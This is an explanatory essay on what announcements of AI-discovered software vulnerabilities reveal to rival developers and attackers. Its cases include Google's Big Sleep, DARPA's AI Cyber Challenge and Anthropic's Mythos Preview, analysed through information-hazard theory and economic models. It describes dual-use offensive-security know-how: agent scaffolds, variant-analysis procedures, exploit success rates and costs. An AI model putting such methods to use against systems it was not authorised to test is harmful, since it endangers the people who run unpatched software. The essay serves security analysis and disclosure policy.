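# Announcing AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities: What Rival Developers and Attackers Learn

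## What can others learn from the news that an AI found a software flaw?

Security researchers, companies and government agencies have published flaws in other people's software for decades, and since 2024 some of them have credited the discovery to an AI system. Readers of such a notice learn that a program had a particular flaw and that an AI system was able to find it. People who run the program need to know about the flaw. Rival AI developers and attackers can learn something from both facts.

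Google published an early example in November 2024. Big Sleep, an AI agent (a language model that works through a task in steps and uses software tools on the way), had found a memory error in SQLite, a database engine built into a great many other programs. The agent was the joint work of Google DeepMind and Google Project Zero, the company's team for hunting unknown flaws. The team had reported the error in early October and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before any official release contained it. A reader of the team's post could come away with quite a lot:

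- An AI agent can find an exploitable memory error in widely used software that the software's own developers have missed. The team believed theirs was the first public example.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was good enough for the job.
- The team had shown the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes.
- The error sat in one named function. The team printed the faulty code and the input that crashed it.
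- SQLite's usual automated tests had missed it, partly because some of them left out the component concerned or used an old version of it. Another 150 processor-hours of testing missed it too.
- The team thought that a conventional testing tool, built for the particular target, would probably do at least as well as the agent.

A rival who read as far as that last admission had little reason to hurry. Another team's discovery had also contributed, in a small way, to Google's. Team Atlanta, a competitor in the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA (the US defence research agency), had found a flaw in SQLite earlier that year, and the Big Sleep team wrote that this had inspired them to look for a more serious one in the same program.

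### Flaws, exploits and disclosure

For its public catalogue, the CVE Program (2020) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that someone can exploit to cause harm. An exploit is a working program or input that does this. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and a system can be good at one but very poor at the other. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared two models made by their employer, Anthropic, on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. The older model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. When an AI is reported to have found a flaw, it therefore helps to check whether the finder also claims an exploit.

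A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. Once they publish it, usually with a patch, it becomes an N-day, and it stays dangerous on every machine without the patch. The SQLite error that Big Sleep found did not become an N-day because no release ever contained it. That is unusual, and it meant that writing about the flaw carried very little risk.

Most finders follow some form of coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately and withhold the details until a fix is out or a deadline passes. *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that helps finders and vendors work together, describes an ideal sequence in which the vendor confirms the report, prepares a patch and agrees on a date with the finder. On that date the vendor normally releases an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and how to get the patch. The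 flaw then gets an entry in the CVE catalogue, with a number that everyone can use to refer to it. Deadlines exist because vendors used to take too long to fix flaws. Google Project Zero (2019) gives vendors 90 days and, if they meet the deadline, publishes the details 30 days after the fix. By the team's count in July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of its reports.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it code to read, tools to run and instructions to follow, and that checks its results. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot take it back after release. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that misuse of such models is especially hard to prevent and trace.

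### Possibility, method, location, full detail

It helps to sort what an announcement gives away into four levels.

- Possibility is the bare fact that it can be done. Example: Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser.
- Method is how the finder did it. Example: the description by Carlini and colleagues of a scaffold in which many copies of the model each take a different file, starting with the most promising.
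- Location is the software or component that has the flaw. Example: the list in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, which for each unfixed flaw has a vendor, a product and dates.
- Full detail is the exact flaw. Example: Big Sleep's post, with the faulty function printed in it.

These levels of information stay useful for different lengths of time. Full detail about a flaw loses most of its value to an attacker as users install the patch. A method stays useful as long as there is code that nobody has searched with it. Once others learn that an AI can find such a flaw, that knowledge can't be withdrawn.

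Feasibility is also a matter of degree, because it depends on how much the work costs and how much help it needs. Anthropic's researchers put the cost of a thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, at under $20,000. They also wrote that colleagues with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one in the morning. A competitor can draw up a budget from these details, which makes them much more useful than the bare statement that an AI found a flaw in OpenBSD.

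"Found by AI" can describe several quite different procedures. In the same month as the Big Sleep post, Google's OSS-Fuzz project credited AI with finding 26 flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. OSS-Fuzz is a fuzzing service, which feeds programs huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. The language model helped extend that testing, which is very different from having an agent read the code and guess where a flaw might be. An imitator who knows only that AI was involved does not know which procedure to copy.

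Practitioners disagree about how much it helps an attacker to know which component contains a flaw. Google Project Zero argues that it helps very little, since all complex software has flaws and hearing of one more in, say, Android's media server hardly narrows the search. CERT/CC warns that telling the public a problem exists, without telling them what to do about it, can give adversaries an advantage until there is a remedy. Project Zero's argument depends on the search being expensive even after someone has named the component. That was a safe assumption when people did all the searching, but it looks less safe now that a thousand AI runs can cost $20,000.

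Finders seldom keep to a single level of disclosure, mainly because they want people to believe them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so its researchers described most of those only in the abstract and conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. To compensate, they published their scaffold, their costs and full accounts of a few flaws that maintainers had already fixed. They also gave away some information about where an unpatched flaw was. They withheld the program's name but described it as a production virtual machine monitor (the software that keeps cloud customers' machines apart) with memory-safety protections, a description that few programs fit.

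A finder with a product to sell has even more reason to share details. In April 2026 the security firm Theori published Copy Fail, a Linux flaw found by its AI tool Xint Code. On its page about the flaw, Xint said the scan took about an hour, named the part of the Linux kernel it had scanned, and pointed readers to a write-up with the prompt. It added that the same scan had found other serious flaws, which were still in coordinated disclosure. Readers thus got full details of one flaw, along with a method and a fairly small area to search for the others.

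Some finders reveal their method on principle. The Big Sleep team wrote that they wanted to keep the gap between the public and private state of the art as small as possible, which requires disclosing the technique.

### Four things that can help an imitator

Suppose someone produces a similar tool, or an attack on the same program, a month after an announcement. They may have learned less from the announcement than from the maintainer's advisory or patch, a released tool, or using the model itself. Each of these can become available on a different day from the announcement.

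One example is a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. On 26 March 2026, the FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-26:08.rpcsec_gss* (2026) named the faulty module, described the missing size check, linked to the patch and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". Anthropic announced Mythos Preview twelve days later and presented this flaw as one of the model's finds. By then, Carlini and colleagues noted, an outside security company had got the older Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, with some human guidance. That company cannot have needed the Mythos announcement, and presumably worked from the advisory and the patch with a model it could already use. Even before Anthropic made its claim in public, anyone who read the credit in March had a hint that AI could find such flaws.

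Project Zero considers a public source-code patch usually equivalent to disclosure, even when the developers do not mark it as a security fix, because attackers study patches to find the underlying flaw. Anthropic's researchers call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". Full details of a flaw in open-source software therefore tend to get out on the day of the fix, whatever the finder writes in a blog post.

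Releasing a tool helps others more than describing it does, because they can run it without having to reinvent it. The competitors in DARPA's contest built cyber reasoning systems, which *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest, describes as fully autonomous systems that use language models to discover and patch vulnerabilities. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that four of the seven finalists released their systems as open-source software on the day of the final results, and that the other three would follow. Anyone using these systems would still need to pay for a language model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each given every finalist $50,000 in credits.

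Anthropic announced Mythos Preview publicly on 7 April but restricted access to the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) limited use to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and the company had no plans for general release. Google was a launch partner, so at least one rival developer could use the model for defensive purposes as well as read the announcement. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic widened its programme for vetted security professionals to three tiers of access, which include a later Mythos model. If a security firm starts finding more flaws after that date, the April announcement is unlikely to be the cause.

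The main cases, by date:

- August 2024: DARPA (2024) holds the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge and sends seven teams to the final.
- November 2024: Google announces Big Sleep's first SQLite flaw, with full detail.
- July 2025: Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, announces for Google that Big Sleep has found another SQLite flaw, one previously known only to attackers.
- August 2025: Google announces Big Sleep's first batch of 20 flaws, as covered in TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*.
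- 8 August 2025: DARPA announces the contest's winners, 18 real flaws found during the final, and the first four tool releases.
- 26 March 2026: the FreeBSD Project issues its advisory and patch.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives selected organisations access.
- 29 April 2026: Theori publishes Copy Fail, which it had reported to Linux's security team on 23 March, by the dates in Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher*.

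### Who reads the news, and what they lack

How much the news helps someone depends on what they were missing. To find and exploit a flaw with AI, a person must believe it will work and have a method, a target and the means (a capable model, money and skilled people). Defenders need much the same things to find and fix a flaw.

Ordinary users cannot act on the news that an AI has found thousands of flaws in unnamed programs. They need to know which of their own systems has a flaw and where to get the patch, and an advisory is far more useful for that than an announcement.

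Maintainers, the people who look after the code, mostly lack resources. In August 2025, Niedermayer (2025), a developer of the video software FFmpeg, told the project's mailing list that 17 security flaws reported through OSS-Fuzz were still open and that fully AI-generated reports from Big Sleep were now arriving as well. He said the stream of security issues had helped delay the next release. He already accepted that AI could find flaws, and he asked for volunteers.

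Less skilled criminals also lack the means to act on such news, and wait for someone else to supply them. Project Zero observes that attackers who rely on public flaws prefer the ones that need little extra work, or wait for a finished exploit to leak. Theori published a proof-of-concept exploit (a small working demonstration) along with the details of Copy Fail, and hundreds more were circulating within five days. A researcher said in CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* that most of them appeared to be copies with cosmetic changes. The people who made those copies had the full details, and could not have made them from a statement that AI can find flaws in Linux. Underground shops also sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to the International AI Safety Report's press release, carried as AAP's *2026 International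 AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

Project Zero argues that an attacker able to turn one of its bug reports into a reliable attack could usually have built a similar attack without the report. If that is right, a well-funded state intelligence service gains little from the disclosure of any particular flaw. It might gain more from learning how the flaw was found, or that a model can now do in a few hours what takes its specialists weeks.

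Security firms have skilled people and know where to look. They are most likely to lack the strongest model, and sometimes the method. Theori had both well before Copy Fail, having come third in DARPA's contest the previous August.

Rival laboratories already have models, money and engineers, and can pick their targets from any list of popular software. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to find or exploit flaws, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Their prompt was about a paragraph long. A competitor that believed this account would learn no special method to copy, but would have reason to think its own next model might be able to do the same.

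## Why would merely knowing that something is possible help a rival or an attacker?

A competitor who learns no method from an announcement still learns that somebody succeeded. People recognized that this knowledge alone is useful long before AI, and the classic example is the atomic bomb. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener criticized what he saw as blind and excessive military secrecy in McCarthy-era America. He argued that the most important single piece of information anyone could release about atomic explosives was that they exist, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer approaches it differently and is already about halfway to solving it.

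Wiener did not measure anything, and "halfway" is a figure of speech. The bomb is also a poor test of his remark, because Soviet physicists had begun work on one before Hiroshima and had help from spies inside the American project. But the reasoning behind the remark is easy to lay out:

1. People who might try to reach a goal are unsure whether anyone can reach it.
2. Because of this doubt, they spend little on trying, or nothing.
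3. A credible demonstration removes the doubt.
4. They therefore start sooner and keep going through more failures.

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) names several ways this can go wrong. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data, such as the blueprint of a bomb, create a data hazard, and full details of a flaw belong in this category. A general idea can create an idea hazard even without the details, since a well-prepared developer may be able to work out the rest. Bostrom includes merely demonstrating that something is possible among idea hazards, and says it can make someone more likely to try to repeat the achievement and succeed.

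Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which the information is already public and drawing attention to it causes the harm. An adversary has to search through countless ways to do damage, and anyone who singles out the most potent ones shortens that search. A template hazard comes from an example that others imitate, such as a way of organising work that a competitor can copy without seeing a technical document. An announcement about AI and software flaws can create all of these hazards at once. Bostrom declines to estimate how common or serious they are, so his categories don't measure the size of the effect.

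### How belief turns into persistence

A simple example shows roughly how much this knowledge can help. A team is deciding whether to try something that may be impossible. Success is worth 100 and ends the project, and each attempt costs 5. If the goal is feasible, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, regardless of earlier results. If it isn't feasible, every attempt fails.

Let *p* be the team's estimate of the probability that the goal is feasible. The next attempt brings in *p* × 0.2 × 100 = 20*p* on average, so it is worth its cost of 5 as long as *p* is above 0.25. What the team learns from trying adds no further value here, though it would in many problems of this kind. A success ends the project and a failure only lowers *p*, so an attempt that isn't worth making for its own sake cannot lead to a later one that is.

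After a failure, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

new *p* = 0.8*p* / (1 − 0.2*p*)

The numerator is the probability that the goal is feasible and the attempt failed anyway. The denominator is the total probability of failure, whether or not the goal is feasible. The calculation is easier in odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), because each failure multiplies the odds by 0.8. The team gives up when the odds drop below 1/3, equivalent to a belief of 0.25.

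A team that starts at 0.5 has odds of 1. Its belief falls with each failure, to 0.444, 0.390, 0.339, 0.291 and then 0.247, and it gives up after the fifth. A team that starts at 0.95 has odds of 19. After 18 failures its belief is still 0.255, so it tries once more, and when that attempt fails its belief drops to 0.215 and it stops. A team that starts at 0.2 is already below the threshold, so it never tries.

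| Starting belief | Failures before giving up | Most it will spend | Chance of success if the goal is feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 (never starts) | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 95 | 99% |

The three teams are equally skilled and face the same costs. After five failures, the team that started at 0.5 gives up, but the team that started at 0.95 still sees a 0.86 probability that the task is feasible. It treats the failures as bad luck, which may be close to what Wiener meant by a changed attitude.

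The value of the news to a team depends on how confident the team already was. When the goal is feasible, a success takes five attempts on average and so costs 25, which leaves a profit of 75. A team's expected profit is then 75 times its chance of success, which comes to about 50 for the team with confidence of 0.5 and 74 for the team at 0.95. Suppose an announcement raises every team's confidence to 0.95. The team that had been at 0.2 gains 74, since it would have done nothing without the news. The team at 0.5 gains about 24. A team already at 0.9 gains less than 2, because it would have made up to 15 attempts anyway.

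So the same announcement can help a team that doubts the goal is possible a great deal, and barely help one that already believes it is. A false announcement can also harm its readers. If the goal is out of reach, a team that trusts the announcement wastes 95, while the team at 0.5 would have stopped after losing 25.

### Do the premises hold for AI and software flaws?

By April 2026, after Big Sleep and DARPA's contest, no well-informed laboratory could have had much doubt that AI can find real flaws. But it could still doubt whether a general-purpose model could also write working exploits, and how much money and help that would take. Any effect of the Mythos Preview announcement on beliefs must therefore have come mostly from its claims about exploits and what they required.

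Rivals also pick up hints without any announcement. The economist Miaomiao Dong studies a game in which one player starts out knowing more than the other about whether a line of research will be fruitful. The less informed player sees how hard the other is working and takes continued effort as a sign that the research is promising. A laboratory that says nothing but keeps hiring exploit writers may therefore reveal much the same thing as one that issues a press release. Conspicuous secrecy can be worse because, as Bostrom points out, an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable and put more work into it.

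A standard result in the economics of research is that doubt limits spending. *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms that do not know how easy an innovation will be. As time passes without success, they grow more pessimistic, cut their research budgets and may leave the race.

But doubt only deters people when an attempt takes a lot of money or effort. If an attempt in the worked example cost 1 instead of 5, the threshold would fall to 0.05, and the sceptical team, which puts the probability that the goal is feasible at 0.2, would make up to seven attempts without hearing any news. If the goal was feasible, the team would have a 79% chance of success. Anthropic's runs over OpenBSD cost less than $20 each. Someone who already has a suitable model can simply test it on a given program, and hardly needs an existence proof. The proof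 should matter more to a developer deciding whether to spend months of work and a lot of computing power building such a model.

How much doubt a demonstration removes depends on how much people trust it. To raise the probability they give a claim from 0.2 to 0.95, readers have to think the announcement is 76 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. (The odds have to rise from 1/4 to 19.) Big Sleep's first post might meet that standard, because readers could reproduce the crash themselves. A company's summary of flaws it cannot yet describe would probably fall well short.

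Even a vague announcement can do harm. Suppose the sceptical team thinks a company's claim is only three times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. The team's belief that the goal is feasible rises from 0.2 to 0.43, which is still doubtful but above the threshold. It now makes up to four attempts, which raises its chance of success from zero to 59% if the goal is feasible. In this example, most of the help comes from getting the team to start, and fairly weak evidence is enough for that.

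### Rivals who watch one another

The worked example has one team, but real developers can see some of what the others are doing and may be competing for the same prize. Economists have modelled these two complications separately.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, study players who learn from one another. (A bandit is a slot machine.) Each player divides its effort between a safe option, which pays a known amount *s* per unit of time, and a risky one, which is either good for all players or bad for all of them. A good risky option pays out at random moments, at an average rate of λ for a player at full effort, and its average return *g* is higher than *s*. A bad one never pays. All players see one another's effort and results. The paper's example is oil companies at an unexplored site, where one company's strike would lead all the others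 to drill there too.

As long as nobody succeeds, the players' shared belief *p* falls at the rate *K*λ*p*(1 − *p*), where *K* is their total effort on the risky option. When any player first succeeds, *p* jumps to 1. This matches the worked example, except that the other players' failures now also lower each player's belief.

Since everybody learns from everybody's attempts, each player is tempted to let the others pay for them. If *N* players cooperated, they would keep exploring until their belief fell to

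*p*\* = μ*s* / ((μ + *N*)(*g* − *s*) + μ*s*)

where μ is the discount rate (how much the players prefer money now to money later) divided by λ. Take *g* to be four times *s*, and μ to be 1. One player alone gives up when its belief reaches 0.14. Four who cooperate carry on down to 0.06, because each result is useful to all four. But if the four look after themselves, then in the game's only symmetric equilibrium they all abandon the risky option at 0.14, as if each of them were alone. A whole field can thus drop a feasible goal too early, and in such a field one public success changes what everybody does.

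The model assumes rivals can see more than they usually do. Companies tend to announce their successes and keep quiet about their failures, so a real competitor becomes suddenly more confident when a success is announced, but doesn't see many of the earlier failures that would have slowly lowered its confidence.

In this model, the pioneer gains nothing when its success encourages the others to explore. Keller and colleagues show that players do not explore longer in the hope of drawing the others in and learning from their results, because only a success draws the others in, and a player who has succeeded already knows all it needs to know. A developer that announces a breakthrough must therefore have some other reason, such as customers, prestige or a wish to warn people.

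The least realistic assumption for a commercial race is that the others' enthusiasm does not harm the pioneer either. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models a race in which firms do not know how hard a discovery is, and one of them succeeds at an intermediate stage. The firms behind it are now less likely to win, but they also learn that the project may be easier than they feared, a reaction that Choi sums up as "If you can do that, why not me?" Depending on which effect is larger, the leader's success can slow its rivals down or speed them up.

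In the worked example, a rival's announcement can either encourage a team or make it stop. The team that puts the probability of feasibility at 0.5 would have made up to five attempts at a prize of 100. When a rival announces success, the team's belief rises to 0.95, but the prize for coming second is only 40. The threshold for carrying on is now 0.625, and the team makes up to 11 attempts, because its greater confidence outweighs the smaller prize. If the second prize is below 25, no attempt is worth making even for a team that is certain of feasibility, so the announcement ends the project.

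Choi thinks the model may explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation, presumably because a leader who uses it shows its rivals that the problem can be solved. Bostrom makes a related point about weapons research. A leader's discoveries eventually leak, so a country that wants to keep its lead as long as possible may do best to advance only as fast as it must.

For software flaws, the two effects apply to different things. News that a particular flaw has been found discourages others from looking for it, because a patch is coming and the flaw will soon be worth less. But learning that AI can find flaws of that kind barely reduces the reward for finding others, because there is so much other software to search. A competing laboratory is in between, since it can still sell a model that does the same thing a few months later, though perhaps to fewer customers and at a lower price.

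### Belief does not supply the means

Every team in the worked example had a one-in-five chance of success per attempt. Suppose a less capable team succeeds only once in fifty attempts, even when the goal is feasible. An attempt then brings in at most 2 on average and costs 5. The team should not try even if it is certain that the goal is feasible, so a perfectly convincing demonstration is worth nothing to it.

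Das, Klein and Schmid (2019), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, add this kind of inequality to the oil-company game by giving two players different technologies for exploring the risky option. They find that there is always an equilibrium in which the player with the worse technology explores when its confidence in the risky option is above a cut-off and stops when it falls below. How much a piece of news changes that player's behaviour depends on how good its technology is and how confident it was before.

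After August 1945 every government knew that a nuclear weapon was possible, but only a handful have built one. The rest lacked the material, the industry or the wish. Likewise, the news that Mythos Preview can write exploits does not supply a model, computing power or skill. A large laboratory that has all three and only needs convincing that it can be done would gain the most from the news. But large laboratories are also the most likely to have been convinced already, and one that was about to do the work anyway would gain only time.

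Someone who comes to believe a goal is achievable can look for the means they lack. They may hire a specialist, rent a better model or wait until one becomes available. The news can therefore prompt a search for means, perhaps long before any attack or product appears.

### A warning that drew attention

In at least one documented case, a dangerous group credited its enemy's warnings with giving it an idea. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna describe the case in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul that the seller said came from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. One held a message to Atif, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. Zawahiri had been reading about biological weapons,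 and wrote that the group had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". What had caught his eye was the enemy's frequent warning that almost anyone could make such weapons from materials that were easy to get.

He did not name the warnings he had in mind. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that one may have come from William Cohen, the US defence secretary. On television in November 1997, Cohen held up a bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of him with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan later.

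The message is unusually direct evidence. It was private, so Zawahiri was not trying to impress the public, and he described the attention effect in almost the same terms Bostrom used twelve years later. Work on the weapons began the following month. Besides raising the topic, the warnings included the claim that the weapons were easy to make.

It is much less clear that the warnings caused the programme. Al-Qaeda had set up a committee on weapons of mass destruction when it formalised its structure in the early 1990s, and bin Laden had declared in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) attributes the group's work to a longstanding ambition. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* draws on a manuscript in which a purported member of the group's ruling council wrote that the leaders first wanted a deterrent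 against the United States and pursued nuclear weapons as the most convincing one. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, dated the group's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. That would make the interest a response to another group's demonstration rather than to a warning. The account that best fits this evidence is that al-Qaeda already wanted a weapon of mass destruction and the warnings helped it choose which one. That is still an attention hazard, but a smaller one than Zawahiri's sentence suggests on its own.

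The group had a budget of between $2,000 and $4,000 to act on the idea. Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist would be quickest and cheapest, and the group recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, who failed to obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. The microbiologist's successor had a laboratory that lasted until the invasion. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further along than the intelligence agencies first believed, but it never led to an attack. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and better equipment, but the only anthrax it could obtain was a harmless strain used for vaccines.

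In terms of the worked example, the warnings raised the group's belief without improving its chance of success per attempt. They may even have led the group to overestimate that chance by making the work sound easy. An attacker who reads about AI-found flaws faces fewer obstacles, since the source code of many targets is public and models can be rented. The same effect occurs among people with good intentions, as when another team's discovery of a flaw in SQLite prompted Google's team to look there.

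Zawahiri's message came to light only because a reporter happened to buy the computer that held it. There is no comparable record of groups that heard the same warnings and ignored them, so this case doesn't show how often a warning has such an effect.

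## What did Big Sleep and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveal, and who built on it?

Google's search of SQLite is a better-documented case of news prompting others to act, because the people it prompted said so publicly. The case began at the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal in August 2024, where DARPA planted flaws in five open-source programs, including SQLite, the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx, and gave all five to nearly 40 automated systems. Together, the systems found 22 of the planted flaws and patched 15.

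Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, also found a flaw in SQLite that nobody had planted. According to Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*, the team did not know in advance that SQLite would be included, and the find earned no points because only planted flaws counted. The flaw was minor. A text-search function took its options in pairs, and if the second half of a pair was missing, it read past the end of a list and crashed on a null pointer. SQLite's developers fixed it on 6 August. DARPA published the semifinal results on 11 August, and by 16 August a message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024) had shared them with security researchers.

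Google's team, which wrote that Team Atlanta's find had "inspired us", reported its own SQLite flaw in early October.

### What Google could have learned from Team Atlanta

Google had the full details of Team Atlanta's flaw, but they can't have been much use. The two flaws were in unrelated parts of SQLite, and the code change that led Google's agent to its find didn't involve text search, where Team Atlanta's flaw was.

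Google did not get a method from Team Atlanta either. The team described its approach only in outline, as language-model agents that imitate the habits of experienced code auditors and use conventional analysis tools, and did not release its code until a year later. Google already had its own method, since Big Sleep had grown out of Naptime, an earlier Google framework that gave a language model a security researcher's tools.

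Google learned from Team Atlanta's find that an automated system had found a real flaw in SQLite, despite all the testing the program had been through. Georgia Tech, where much of Team Atlanta works, tells the story as if Google's researchers saw the team's system, Atlantis, succeed and then sent their own model to look for flaws. Google itself claims less. Its Big Sleep team had been practising on small programs with known flaws and was ready for a first extensive test on real software. The team would have needed a target anyway, and Team Atlanta's find helped it choose SQLite. Without the semifinal, Big Sleep would probably have started on a different program, and the SQLite flaw it found might have reached an official release.

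### How Big Sleep found its flaw

The team used variant analysis, which starts from a known mistake and looks for similar ones. Google Project Zero had noticed that attackers kept exploiting close relatives of flaws that developers had already patched. It also thought the task suited language models better than an open-ended search, because the model starts with a definite theory: there was a mistake here, so there is probably another one like it nearby. The procedure was short:

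1. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and threw out the trivial ones and those that only touched documentation.
2. It showed the agent the developer's note on a change, along with the altered lines, and asked it to look through the current code for related problems that might remain.
3. The agent browsed the code, formed a guess about what could go wrong and wrote an input to test it.
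4. It ran SQLite on that input in a debugger (a tool for watching a program as it executes), read the result and revised its guess.

In the successful run, the agent's first guess was vague and partly wrong. Its first test failed because it relied on an extension missing from the agent's copy of SQLite. The agent looked for a substitute among SQLite's built-in features, and the new test crashed a different function from the one the agent had been investigating. That function used a number to pick a column and did not handle the special value −1. The agent explained the cause clearly only after the crash. The flaw was only loosely related to the change the agent had started from, which the team says is also common when people do variant analysis.

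The debugger was therefore important, because it let the agent turn a poor guess into a confirmed flaw. The team had also given the agent a version of SQLite with extra internal checks, one of which stopped the program as soon as the value went wrong. Ordinary releases leave those checks out, so the same mistake would have quietly corrupted memory. A competitor who read the post could copy this setup without seeing any of Google's code.

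The comparison with fuzzing is weaker than it first looks. The team spent the 150 processor-hours running AFL, a general-purpose fuzzer that mutates sample inputs. AFL missed the flaw even though the team made sure the samples contained the relevant keywords and later added them to AFL's dictionary. But as the team admitted, AFL is a poor fit for a database query language, because most random changes to a query make it invalid. A fuzzer written for SQLite would have made the comparison fairer.

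The team's modest view of its agent dates from late 2024 and is now outdated. In 2025, Big Sleep found a SQLite flaw that, according to Google Cloud, attackers were about to use. That August, Google announced 20 flaws found by Big Sleep, including some in the Redis database, a JavaScript engine and a set of printer filters. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reported that Google named the products but withheld the details until maintainers had fixed the flaws. Google's first announcement had given full details.

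Google's *chrome stronger with every update* adds that Big Sleep found flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and graphics code during 2025. Early in 2026, Google built a newer scaffold around Gemini to search the whole browser. SecurityWeek reports that Chrome versions 149 and 150 then fixed 1,072 security flaws, more than the previous 23 versions combined. That increase came from the newer scaffold rather than Big Sleep, although Google presents the scaffold as the next step in the same work.

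### The 2025 final

To take part in the final, the seven teams had to agree to release their systems as open source afterwards. The systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help. *SoK* reports that each team had $85,000 of cloud computing on top of its language-model credit. There were 53 challenges, 48 of which counted, drawn from 24 open-source programs. In some, a system had to search a whole program, and in the others it had to decide whether a recent change to the code had introduced a flaw. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that the language models could not have seen them in training.

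To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or misbehave. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's paper on its system, adds that the input had to go through a harness supplied by the organisers, a small program that feeds data to one part of the software. A proof was worth up to 2 points and a working patch up to 6. Systems could also earn points for judging whether a bug report was genuine, and for correctly linking a proof, a patch and a report that concerned the same flaw. Proofs and patches lost value with time, down to half at the deadline. The organisers then multiplied each challenge's score by

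1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of a team's submissions that were accurate. With 90% accuracy a team lost almost nothing, with 50% it lost about 6%, and with 40% about 13%. The rule let teams take some risks but made it costly to flood the judges with guesses.

The systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. Team Atlanta won $4 million, the security firm Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million.

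Published percentages for these results differ. The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) reported that the systems found 77% of the planted flaws (54 of 70). DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which *SoK* also gives, so the systems found 86%. DARPA also says the systems patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but 68% is 43 of all 63 planted flaws. They patched 80% of the 54 they identified.

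The same mistake misrepresents the progress since the semifinal. DARPA compares the 68% with 25% a year earlier, and both figures are correct as shares of all planted flaws. But the semifinal systems patched 15 of the 22 flaws they found, which is also 68%. They were already fairly good at repairing what they found, and most of the improvement came from finding more flaws.

The number of real, unplanted flaws is less certain. DARPA announced 18, with 11 patches. *SoK* lists 25, of which the systems patched 12, possibly because of a later and more careful count. Many of the 25 only make a program crash or run out of memory, so the total does not represent 25 ways to take over a computer. *SoK* names the project and type of error for each flaw but leaves out the details. Maintainers were still working on some of the fixes at the time, so this list too disclosed where to find unfixed flaws.

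A rival might also misread DARPA's reported average cost of about $152 per "competition task" as the price of searching a program. DARPA must have been counting something smaller than a challenge, because the spending table in *SoK* shows that the seven teams spent at least $355,000 in total, or nearly $1,000 per team for each of the 53 challenges.

### What a rival could learn from the scoreboard

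*SoK* was written by a group that included members of several finalist teams and had access to the organisers' records and the released code. It explains Team Atlanta's win differently from a competitor who saw only the final ranking, who would have concluded that the team had by far the best technique.

| Team | Final score | Points for finding | Points for patching | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
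| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | Failed on one Java program |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | Stopped after the third of seven phases |
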